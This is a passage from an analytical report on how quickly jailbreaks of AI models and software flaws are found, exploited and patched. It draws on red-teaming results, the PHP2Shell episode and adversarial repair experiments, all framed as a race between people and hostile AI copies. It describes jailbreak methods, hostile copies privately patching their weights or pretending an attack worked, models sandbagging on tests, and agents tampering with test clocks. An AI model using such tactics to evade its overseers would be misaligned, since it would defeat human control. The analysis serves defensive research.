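OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, held up better. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that repeating old jailbreaks and systematically varying them produced no working exploits on a benchmark. Searches for new kinds of jailbreak found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing organizations with gray-box access then found no jailbreak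 serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

### Adding a filter

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can repair the model itself or the system around it. Repairing the surrounding system usually means adding or adjusting a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a company that runs the model on its own servers can in principle do it in hours or days.

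*Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, showed that such a repair might need only one example of each type of jailbreak. The researchers had a language model write many variations on each example, then trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by more than 15. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to foresee every attack, but does have to notice each new type soon after someone uses it.

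Companies have since made this kind of response routine. The UK AI Security Institute says safeguards improved partly because of faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks, extra monitoring and better training. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a protection and tests again.

GPT-5.6's main filter has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content and decides whether to block it. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause a reply while another check runs. In a deliberately difficult test, the main filter caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6 percent of high-risk hacking cases.

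Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol stop about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they cause friction for ordinary users. Copies that filtered one another's messages this strictly would lose some of the messages they needed to coordinate. They would also have to retrain the classifiers that read a model's internal activity whenever they changed models, because patterns of activity differ between models. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model.

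There is little public evidence on how long individual repairs take. Private testers got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI had dealt with all their findings by the model's release on 9 July. Each repair therefore took at most about five weeks, and many may have taken a day. OpenAI had also worked on the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

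Confirming that a repair works can take longer than installing it. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that the institute couldn't verify the final version. Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026 after someone reported a flaw, far longer than it should take to write a filter.

The developer also has to hear about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. People planning to attack hostile AI copies would not report the flaws they found.

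### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how the model itself responds, so the repair still works if an attack gets past the filters. It takes longer because the developer has to gather examples of attacks, train on them, and check that the model hasn't become worse at something else.

OpenAI says that, of its last two flagship models, it mainly strengthened the filters and monitors for GPT-5.6 and put more work into the model itself for Astra. It had AI attackers produce jailbreaks and trained Astra to resist them, a form of the adversarial training that KataGo received. On a fixed set of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra refused 97.3 percent. On attacks seeking help with hacking, the rates were 59.0 and 91.5 percent.

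These gains partly reflect the choice of test. The attackers had designed the prompts to break OpenAI's earlier models, so Sol's 5.8 percent is a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary harmful requests. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against other attackers that adapted during a conversation. Its training therefore seems to have helped against attacks it hadn't seen. KataGo's training generalized less well, since a newly trained adversary could still beat it in most games.

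OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. That gap doesn't show how long a repair by retraining takes, because Astra was a new and more capable model and OpenAI may have started the work much earlier.

Retraining is the slow part of a fix, but some of it can be done before any attack. OpenAI taught Astra a second, stricter set of limits on biology and hacking, which the company can turn on for accounts it considers risky. AI copies could likewise prepare a cautious mode and switch to it at the first sign of trouble.

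### A repair in one place and a new weakness in another

A new version can also be easier to break than the one it replaces. Franco attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the point release Fable 5.1 with the same requests. He used two methods, adaptive search and a simpler one that rewords each request once without seeing any reply. Across both methods, the success rate fell from 5.76 percent against Opus 4.8 to 2.72 percent against Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1.

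| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single rewording, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

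Much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from replying to only 56 percent of attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search broke Fable 5 about as often as Opus 4.8. With single rewordings, Fable 5.1 was nearly 14 times as easy to break as Fable 5 even when only replies were counted, so missing replies don't explain that difference.

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the rise may come from a better attacker. He is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a company would normally add, and these would lower all the rates.

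In the same release, the success rate of adaptive search on requests that endanger children, one of Fable 5's worst weaknesses, fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. But single rewordings of those requests, which had almost never worked on Fable 5, now worked 4.6 percent of the time. Across both methods, the success rate hardly changed, going from 5.15 to 5.02 percent.

Grok's history is similar. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Timm and colleagues found about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

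An update to the copies might therefore give people an easier flaw than the one they had stored. The copies would need to test a retrained version against every kind of attack again, including kinds that the old version had resisted. In a hurry, they might test only against the attack that had just hit them, and they would then miss a result like Fable 5.1's on single rewordings.

### A known jailbreak that still worked

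Sometimes nobody repairs a known flaw. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request that was made plainly. But a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100 percent of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each worked 99.6 percent of the time.

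The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Any retraining between the two versions left the flaw in place, so an exploit can still work on a model's successor, at least when the developer makes no effective attempt to fix the flaw.

Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official service. Nobody can patch weights that other people have already downloaded, but DeepSeek controlled the servers for this service and could have filtered out a jailbreak that was already public. The flaw persisted there for lack of effort. Hostile AI copies would have a stronger motive to fix known flaws than a company whose users misuse its product, so people shouldn't count on similar neglect from them.

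Public jailbreaks tend to stop working in their exact wording at companies that do patch. FAR.AI's testers assumed that developers would have blocked widely shared prompts, so they rewrote them and kept the underlying mechanisms. The rewritten prompts were enough to jailbreak Grok and Gemini. People attacking AI copies could likewise prepare many variants of one exploit and release a new one after each patch.

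### What a jailbreak would do to a hostile copy

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it can do but the developer trained it to refuse. It leaves the model's abilities almost intact, as the 83.0 and 83.6 percent in OpenAI's test show. A copy that had turned against people would already be ignoring its safety training or have found a way round it, so jailbreaking it would achieve nothing useful and might remove any restraint it had left. The times and costs above are therefore for getting past a model's refusals. Nobody knows whether making a model abandon its own aims would take more or less time.

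People would need an input that makes the copies stop, obey or malfunction. Leftover safety training might offer one, if some message could trigger refusals in the middle of the copies' own work. Fable 5 gave no response in 44 percent of Franco's attempts, which shows that some inputs stop a model from engaging, but a copy pursuing its own aims might not react the same way.

Prompt injection is a closer parallel than jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI agent that reads them abandons its task and follows them. Hidden instructions could in principle divert a hostile copy in the same way, but developers are working hard to prevent such attacks. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to them rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. If a model trained like this turned hostile, the same training would make it harder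 for people to divert. The 0.21 percent of attacks that still worked might matter more than their small share suggests, because people could use only those.

Jailbreakers can also tell whether they have succeeded by reading the model's answer, but a hostile copy might pretend to have fallen for an attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when told to, although by late 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. People who had the weights could look for signs of pretence inside a private copy, but without them they might use up an exploit on live copies and learn little about whether it had worked.

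People practising on live copies might also lose their access. OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated attempts at harmful work and can restrict or ban them. Hostile copies could cut off suspicious senders in the same way. Most of the short discovery times above come from testers who had permission to keep trying.

The methods used to find jailbreaks apply to this race better than the times taken to find and fix them. An automated attacker needs a way to score each attempt. People with the weights could run the same search on a private copy, scoring each attempt by whether the copy stopped working rather than whether it gave a forbidden answer. The fast repairs all came from companies that could change a filter for every user at once, and hostile copies could match that speed only if they controlled the servers.

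## Software: the time from disclosure to attack and to repair

For decades, security teams have recorded when flaws in ordinary software became public, when attackers first used them and when owners installed the repairs. These records cover far more cases than there are for Go or chatbots. They also cover the step of getting a finished patch onto millions of machines that belong to other people, which hardly matters when one company runs a model on its own servers.

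### The life of a flaw

A flaw usually starts as a programmer's mistake and may go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds it normally reports it privately to the maintainers, who try to reproduce it, judge how dangerous it is and write a patch. Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. On that date the maintainers release the patch and disclose the flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Owners of affected systems then have to install the patch, while attackers study the same announcement to work out how to exploit the flaw. If an attacker finds the flaw first, nobody reports it, and the maintainers may learn of this "zero-day" from its victims.

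People have to judge reports of software flaws. PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors to do this. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that one of them must read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before the report gets a verdict. The group receives far more reports than before because AI now helps outsiders find flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, it published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

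A week after Daubois's article, PHP released an emergency patch for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server.

### PHP2Shell: two years of delay and a ten-week repair

A PHP developer had found the first sign of the worse flaw in 2024 while repairing something else, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an exploit was possible, but nobody could build one. Every repair they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus but couldn't agree, and it stopped and restarted the work for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

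On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server through this flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. From then on the repair was the Foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock. Another firm, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) says that the team had a draft repair on 25 September and the final version, which changed 390 files, on 18 October. The release came ten weeks after Calif's report.

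The team had planned the release for 22 October. On 20 October, screenshots of an exploit tool spread online and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, so PHP released the patch a day early, at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. In *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports on the episode, Tsai (2026) quotes Amazon's security staff, who found that someone had already tried an exploit on one of their decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the sender had learned of the flaw. On release day, Amazon found several versions of exploit code, the earliest from about 02:00, twelve hours before the patch came out.

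During those hours owners could only work around the flaws. Some took their websites offline, and others followed the most repeated advice, to switch off one PHP setting. Daubois points out that this setting concerned only the less serious flaw, and that none of the articles Daubois had read mentioned the workaround listed first in the official advisory. AI copies trying to block an attack they only partly understood could make the same mistake.

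### Hundreds of thousands of attempts, few successes

Mass activity began shortly after the release, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A decoy server run by Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, recorded a successful break-in by 24 October. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the monitoring firm GreyNoise, reports 209,276 exploitation attempts from 414 internet addresses by 28 October. Only two succeeded against the firm's sensors, both from a single address. Many attempts may have hit sensors that weren't running vulnerable software, so these figures don't give a success rate. They are consistent, though, with SC Media UK's late-October article *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and with Whittaker (2026), who wrote on 30 October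 in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

Owners' quick patching probably helped, but the flaw was also hard to exploit. Wiz knew of no public exploit that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary server, although some of its partners had private ones that worked on a variety of targets. In Tsai's collection, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explains that the attack depends on two requests landing in the same slot on the server. That is easy to arrange on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. An exploit that people had perfected on an idle private copy of an AI could similarly fail against live copies that were in the middle of other work.

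A few attackers who chose their targets did better. On 25 October the security company Dream found traces of what looked like a Chinese campaign, carried out with the help of AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit against the operating system. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

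The October patch was incomplete. Two days after its release, somebody disclosed a related flaw, and the updates expected to fix it came only on 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). Those updates patched seven critical flaws, including a gap in the October patch (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the old route. KataGo's patches likewise left it open to variations of known attacks.

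People still disagree about whether the alarm was justified. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. There were no mass attacks, but nobody knows how many there would have been if owners had patched at their usual speed.

### Why published attack times disagree

The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure, or its patch, and the first known attack. For PHP2Shell it could take several values, depending on whose records are used. The first attempt Amazon recorded came four days before the patch, which gives minus four days. Karimi's decoy server gives about three days, and GreyNoise's own sensors give seven. After five days, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added PHP2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Security companies' published figures for thousands of flaws differ for similar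 reasons.

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The mean can be negative even if many of the attacks came after the patch. For example, if attackers first used five flaws 90 days before the patch, 30 days before, on the day itself, 20 days after and 65 days after, the mean is minus seven days and the median is zero.

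The security company VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's publication in the public catalogue to the earliest evidence of an attack. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws, whatever their age, that it added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 116 of them, or 23.43 percent, on or before the day of publication. The first evidence came within a month for another 75, later in the first year for 156, and after more than a year for 148. The median time was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

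| Company | Flaws counted | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | exploited flaws, 2025 | patch released | first attack | mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck | 495 exploited flaws of any age, first half of 2026 | flaw published | earliest evidence of an attack | median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | severe, newly disclosed flaws, 2025 | flaw published | entry on CISA's list | median of 5 days |

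Most of the gap between Mandiant's mean of minus 7 days and VulnCheck's median of 80 must come from differences in their samples, because VulnCheck's mean would be even further from Mandiant's. If each of VulnCheck's 495 flaws had the shortest time in its band, and those attacked on or before publication counted as zero, the mean would still be about 270 days, because 55 of the flaws were more than four years old. An average as low as Mandiant's can't include many flaws that attackers began exploiting years later. The targets also differ. Kutscher links Mandiant's figure to spies who break into network equipment through zero-days, while a third of VulnCheck's flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress.

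The choice between counting from publication and counting from the patch matters most when the two are far apart. PHP published its October flaws within minutes of the patch, so the choice makes no difference there. But the related flaw that became public on 23 October had no patch until 19 November. An attack on 30 October would have come seven days after publication and 20 days before the patch.

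The third row of the table comes from the security company Rapid7 (2026), whose median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Rapid7 counts only newly disclosed flaws, which keeps the median low by excluding older flaws with delays of years. The interval ends when CISA adds the flaw to its list, so it partly measures how quickly officials react. VulnCheck's figures also include a delay, because evidence of an attack often surfaces long after it happens, so the true median is probably below 80 days.

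### Most flaws are never used

These intervals cover only flaws that someone exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 percent of the number published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Some of the newly published flaws will first be attacked years from now, so the final share will be higher, but most published flaws never appear on any list of exploited ones.

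The number of published flaws rose 45 percent over the previous six months, but about 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication, a similar number to 2024 and 2025. This seems to conflict with *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's summary of its yearly study of data breaches, which reports that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Both could be true if AI makes attacks faster without leading attackers to exploit many more flaws.

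AI has so far helped find many software flaws, but attackers have used few of them. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the usual share. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from its search with Claude Mythos, of which Garrity could match 126 to published flaws and one to a real attack. Attackers have used few of these flaws partly because defenders did most of the searching and did not want to attack anyone. People fighting hostile AI copies would want to attack them, but they too would probably find many weaknesses for every one they could turn into a reliable exploit.

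### A patch that nobody has installed

A patch protects a machine only after its owner installs it. Releasing a patch can also make unpatched machines easier to attack, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that more breaches began with exploited flaws than with stolen passwords. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they precede the strongest hacking models.

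In the same study, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable, a security company, supplied some of the data. An owner who patched each flaw 43 days after its publication would have been too late for at least 191 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. CISA now tells US government agencies to install the most urgent patches within three days.

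The security company Qualys, which also contributed to Verizon's study, tracked flaws on individual machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. In 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and about 9 percent had no prospect of being closed soon. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. That is much shorter than the 43 days, partly because it starts at detection and can include only instances that somebody closed.

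Owners were working as fast as before but had more to do, because the number of instances had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Abbasi repeats a suggestion from Verizon's study that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit on any process in which people must rank the problems, approve each change and wait for a suitable time to make it. Qualys sells automated patching and so has an interest in this conclusion, but three years of extra tools and official pressure had barely changed the curve.

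Repair is much faster under central control. By 22 October, a day after the PHP release, the web-hosting company DreamHost had installed the updates across its entire network without its customers having to do anything.

Even a patch installed promptly may come too late to undo an attack. Kutscher describes spies who put a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment, where it routinely survives repairs and restarts. Some of the spies remained for nearly 400 days. The patch closed the hole they had used, but they no longer needed it. People attacking AI copies could likewise use a brief success to take over the update pipeline.

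### Keeping a flaw secret

An attacker who finds a flaw can use it at once or store it. The best-known study of stored flaws is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built or acquired between 2002 and 2016.

The flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart found no property of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay unknown, so the owner of a stockpile can't tell which exploits will last and has good reason to keep several. Some exploits also stopped working on the newest version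 of a program because its developers had rewritten the code for other reasons. Retraining might similarly stop an exploit from working against AI copies.

A government that knows of such a flaw can keep it for spying or report it so that its own citizens' computers get a patch. The case for keeping it depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. If that rate held steady, 84 percent of the flaws would still be secret after three years. A steady rate of loss that matched the flaws' average life of 6.9 years would leave about 65 percent. In either case, an attacker who stored ten flaws would probably still have most of them after three years.

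These estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching. The worse PHP flaw went unreported for over a decade, then Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day, and Wiz reported it less than two weeks later. Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme and many researchers were examining PHP that summer, which makes the coincidence less surprising. But if AI tools lead everyone who looks to the same flaws, those flaws won't stay secret for seven years. Secrets can also leak. Several companies knew of PHP2Shell, and the embargo broke two days before the planned release.

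People with an exploit against hostile AI copies would have more reason to keep it secret than people who find a flaw in ordinary software, because reporting it would give the copies the information they needed to patch it. Secrecy would also be harder, because people would have to work on computers that no hostile copy could read. The PHP Foundation now uses AI to check reports, but people working on this exploit couldn't safely use the same model to help them. And if loyal copies of the model were still running hospitals or power grids, an unreported flaw would leave those systems open to criminals who also found it.

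### Installing a repair in software and in weights

AI copies that controlled their own update pipeline could avoid most of the delays that set Abbasi's limit. They wouldn't have to wait for thousands of owners to notice an announcement, approve the change and schedule it. DreamHost took a day with human staff, and copies running on uniform servers could probably do better. For bugs in the software around the model, this would remove the attackers' most dependable advantage, the machines that stay unpatched long after a fix is released. The copies might also write these patches themselves, as AI agents already do for ordinary software.

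The AI copies could also keep their patches private. PHP's developers had to publish their repair so that everyone could install it, which also let attackers read it. If the copies changed their weights or filters without announcing it, people would learn only that the old exploit had stopped working.

But fast installation leaves less time for testing. The PHP team spent months worrying about what a wrong choice might break. A bad update that reaches every copy within an hour breaks all of them. Careful copies would update a few first and watch the results, which would leave the rest open to attack in the meantime.

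Software and model weights differ more in how they are repaired. Although the PHP repair involved 390 files, programmers knew that when memory ran out at a bad moment, PHP abandoned a task halfway and later treated the half-finished data as complete. They could change that rule and check the code that depended on it. A flaw in a model's weights has no faulty line of code to correct. Wu knew roughly how KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties, but he could only supply examples and wait for training to correct the count. Testers could then check the repair only by trying more positions.

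The contrast is only partial, because the PHP team had readable code and still missed a gap that took another month to close. Copies could also add a filter within hours to block attacks on a flaw in their weights, much as website owners put up workarounds on 20 October. The filter might block only the exact attack they had seen, depending on how well they understood the flaw.

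## AI agents as repairers: what happens when the attacker adapts

PHP's developers took ten weeks to finish their repair. AI agents now patch simpler flaws in under an hour, and hostile copies could use this skill to defend the software they run on. Most tests of automated repair end once a patch stops the original attack, but people fighting the copies would study the patch and adapt their attack.

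### Speed and cost of automated repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test of automated repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of those planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had patched 25 percent. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

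The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the 12 flaws in Java programs and none for the six in programs written in C, an older language in which programmers manage more of the memory themselves.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be anything that scored points, such as finding an input that crashes a program. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. Much of that went to searching for flaws and to several teams repairing the same one.

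Repair alone can be far cheaper. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a triggering input for each of the 63 flaws. Using a model from early 2025, it correctly patched 33 of the flaws, and three runs over all 63 cost less than $120. Reviewers then spent two person-weeks checking its patches and those of a second agent, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

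Reliability mattered as much as skill. The winning system scored nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up, mostly because its two closest rivals stopped working partway through the final. Another system crashed after producing over 1,200 crash inputs for a single flaw and using up its resources. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Hostile copies would have to keep their repair systems running while people tried to break them.

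Newer models repair more flaws. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. The system using GPT-5.5 repaired 178 of them and the one using Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 120. Both exploited more flaws than they repaired, 201 and 167 respectively. A repair counted if the program still built and the known attack no longer worked, which is a lenient standard. The AI Cyber Challenge was stricter because each patch had to withstand every team's crash inputs, but nobody had designed those inputs to get around that particular patch.

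### An attacker that reads the patch

Heldt and colleagues also ran a contest in which the attacker could respond to repairs. They used five software environments with flaws for which no public description or fix existed, so the agents couldn't recall an answer. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had privately reported but the maintainers hadn't yet patched. The fifth was a variant of a protocol they had constructed.

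An attacking agent and a defending agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took turns. In the rounds the main result covers, the defender first changed the program, then the attacker read the patch and tried to break the new version. The defender could see the attacker's exploits. The defender won a round if its program built, still did its job and resisted attack. Otherwise the attacker won.

The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. The table compares these rounds with one-off tests in which seven AI systems tried to either attack or repair the same environments. Scores in those tests ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

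| Environment | Average attack score, one-off | Average repair score, one-off | Rounds with changed code | Rounds the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | 49 | 47 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | 21 | 21 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | 11 | 11 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 14 | 14 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | 22 | 22 |

The total makes repair look more hopeless than the evidence justifies. In environments C, D0 and D1, which supplied 47 of the rounds, agents hardly ever managed a repair even when no attacker was responding, so losses there provide little evidence about adaptation. Environments A and B are more informative because agents could often repair those programs at least partly in one-off tests, yet the defender won only 2 of 70 rounds.

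The rounds were also not independent trials. Each was part of a continuing session, in which the agents could see their earlier work and the program kept its latest changes. A defender that misunderstood the flaw at the start would probably base its next patch on the same misunderstanding. Ten losses in one session might then reflect a single repeated mistake, so 115 out of 117 doesn't mean that a new patch has a 98 percent chance of failing.

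The attacker also won if the defender's patch broke the program, so not every attacker win means that the attacker found a way around a working patch. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to tell what had happened to the patch. In one of them, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and succeeded with a different attack.

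A separate measurement better shows how often a repair leaves another way in. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which the original exploit had stopped working and they had tested at least one other. Another exploit worked in 92 of them, or 18 percent. This figure is also rough, because these periods too came from continuing sessions and some covered half-finished repairs.

The attacker in this experiment had access to the defender's patches, an advantage people might lack, since hostile copies could keep their patches private. But the attacker and defender were the same model, so people who had the hostile model's weights could run the same contest on a private network to learn what kinds of patch the copies tend to write and where those patches fail.

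### Repeated repair with a shared pool of defences

Another experiment went much better for the defender. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) worked on the automatic tests that score AI agents on programming tasks. Agents can often cheat these tests. For example, an agent asked to write a fast program might tamper with the test's clock so that the program appears to take no time.

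Three AI agents took turns in a process to repair a test. A "hacker" tried to pass it without doing the task, a "fixer" changed the test to block the trick, and a "solver" checked that an honest solution still passed. The hacker could read the test's code, which made its attacks more precise. Fixers working on different tasks also pooled their repairs so that they could copy from each other.

The researchers ran the loop for about a day on 100 tasks from KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips. They then checked one repaired test against tricks that people and AI systems had reported publicly, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 62 to 0 percent. The success rates of attacks that two stronger models had devised without hints fell from 76 and 61 percent to 0, although a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written the defences.

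With neither the pool nor the hacker's access to the code, the known tricks still worked 52 percent of the time. They worked 6 percent of the time with the pool alone and 2 percent with code access alone. Every defence left in the finished test came from fixers working on other tasks. KernelBench suits this kind of sharing because its tasks all use the same test code. Hostile copies running on uniform servers would benefit in the same way.

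Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, where the 77 tasks used in the experiment differed more from one another. The success rate of attacks the AI devised itself fell from 39 to 17 percent, but the rate for tricks people had suggested fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Zhong and colleagues argue that hackers and attackers from the same generation of models use similar tricks, so the loop should catch most of what such an attacker would try. It can't protect against tricks the hacker wouldn't find, and they say some of the human tricks took creative leaps that agents still don't make. People attacking hostile copies would therefore benefit from adding their own ideas to those of a private copy.

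The loop also tended to reject honest solutions. On KernelBench, the researchers had saved time by checking repairs against a single reference solution instead of an AI solver. The final test rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models until the researchers had an AI agent relax two of the defences. On Terminal Bench, where the loop did use an AI solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76 to 65 percent. Copies that hardened their systems this way could end up blocking their own work.

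These results conflict less with the 115 lost rounds than they seem to. On KernelBench, the researchers measured success by scoring a fixed collection of attacks against each version of the test, so the attackers never got to see a patch and try again. The hacker inside the loop could respond to patches, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Similarly, after nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo beat the old attacks but lost to a new one. Repeated repair can evidently stop a large stock of known attacks within a day, but someone who can study the latest version may still find another.

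### Proofs that cover every input

A machine-checked proof can end this cycle for some kinds of flaw. Testers try inputs one at a time and may miss the one that triggers the flaw. A proof shows that a program has a certain property for every input within stated limits, and a small, separate program checks each step of the argument. If the property is that the program never crashes, no input within those limits will crash it, even if the attacker has read the whole program.

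Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, explains that the project automatically turned these tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that ordinary fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

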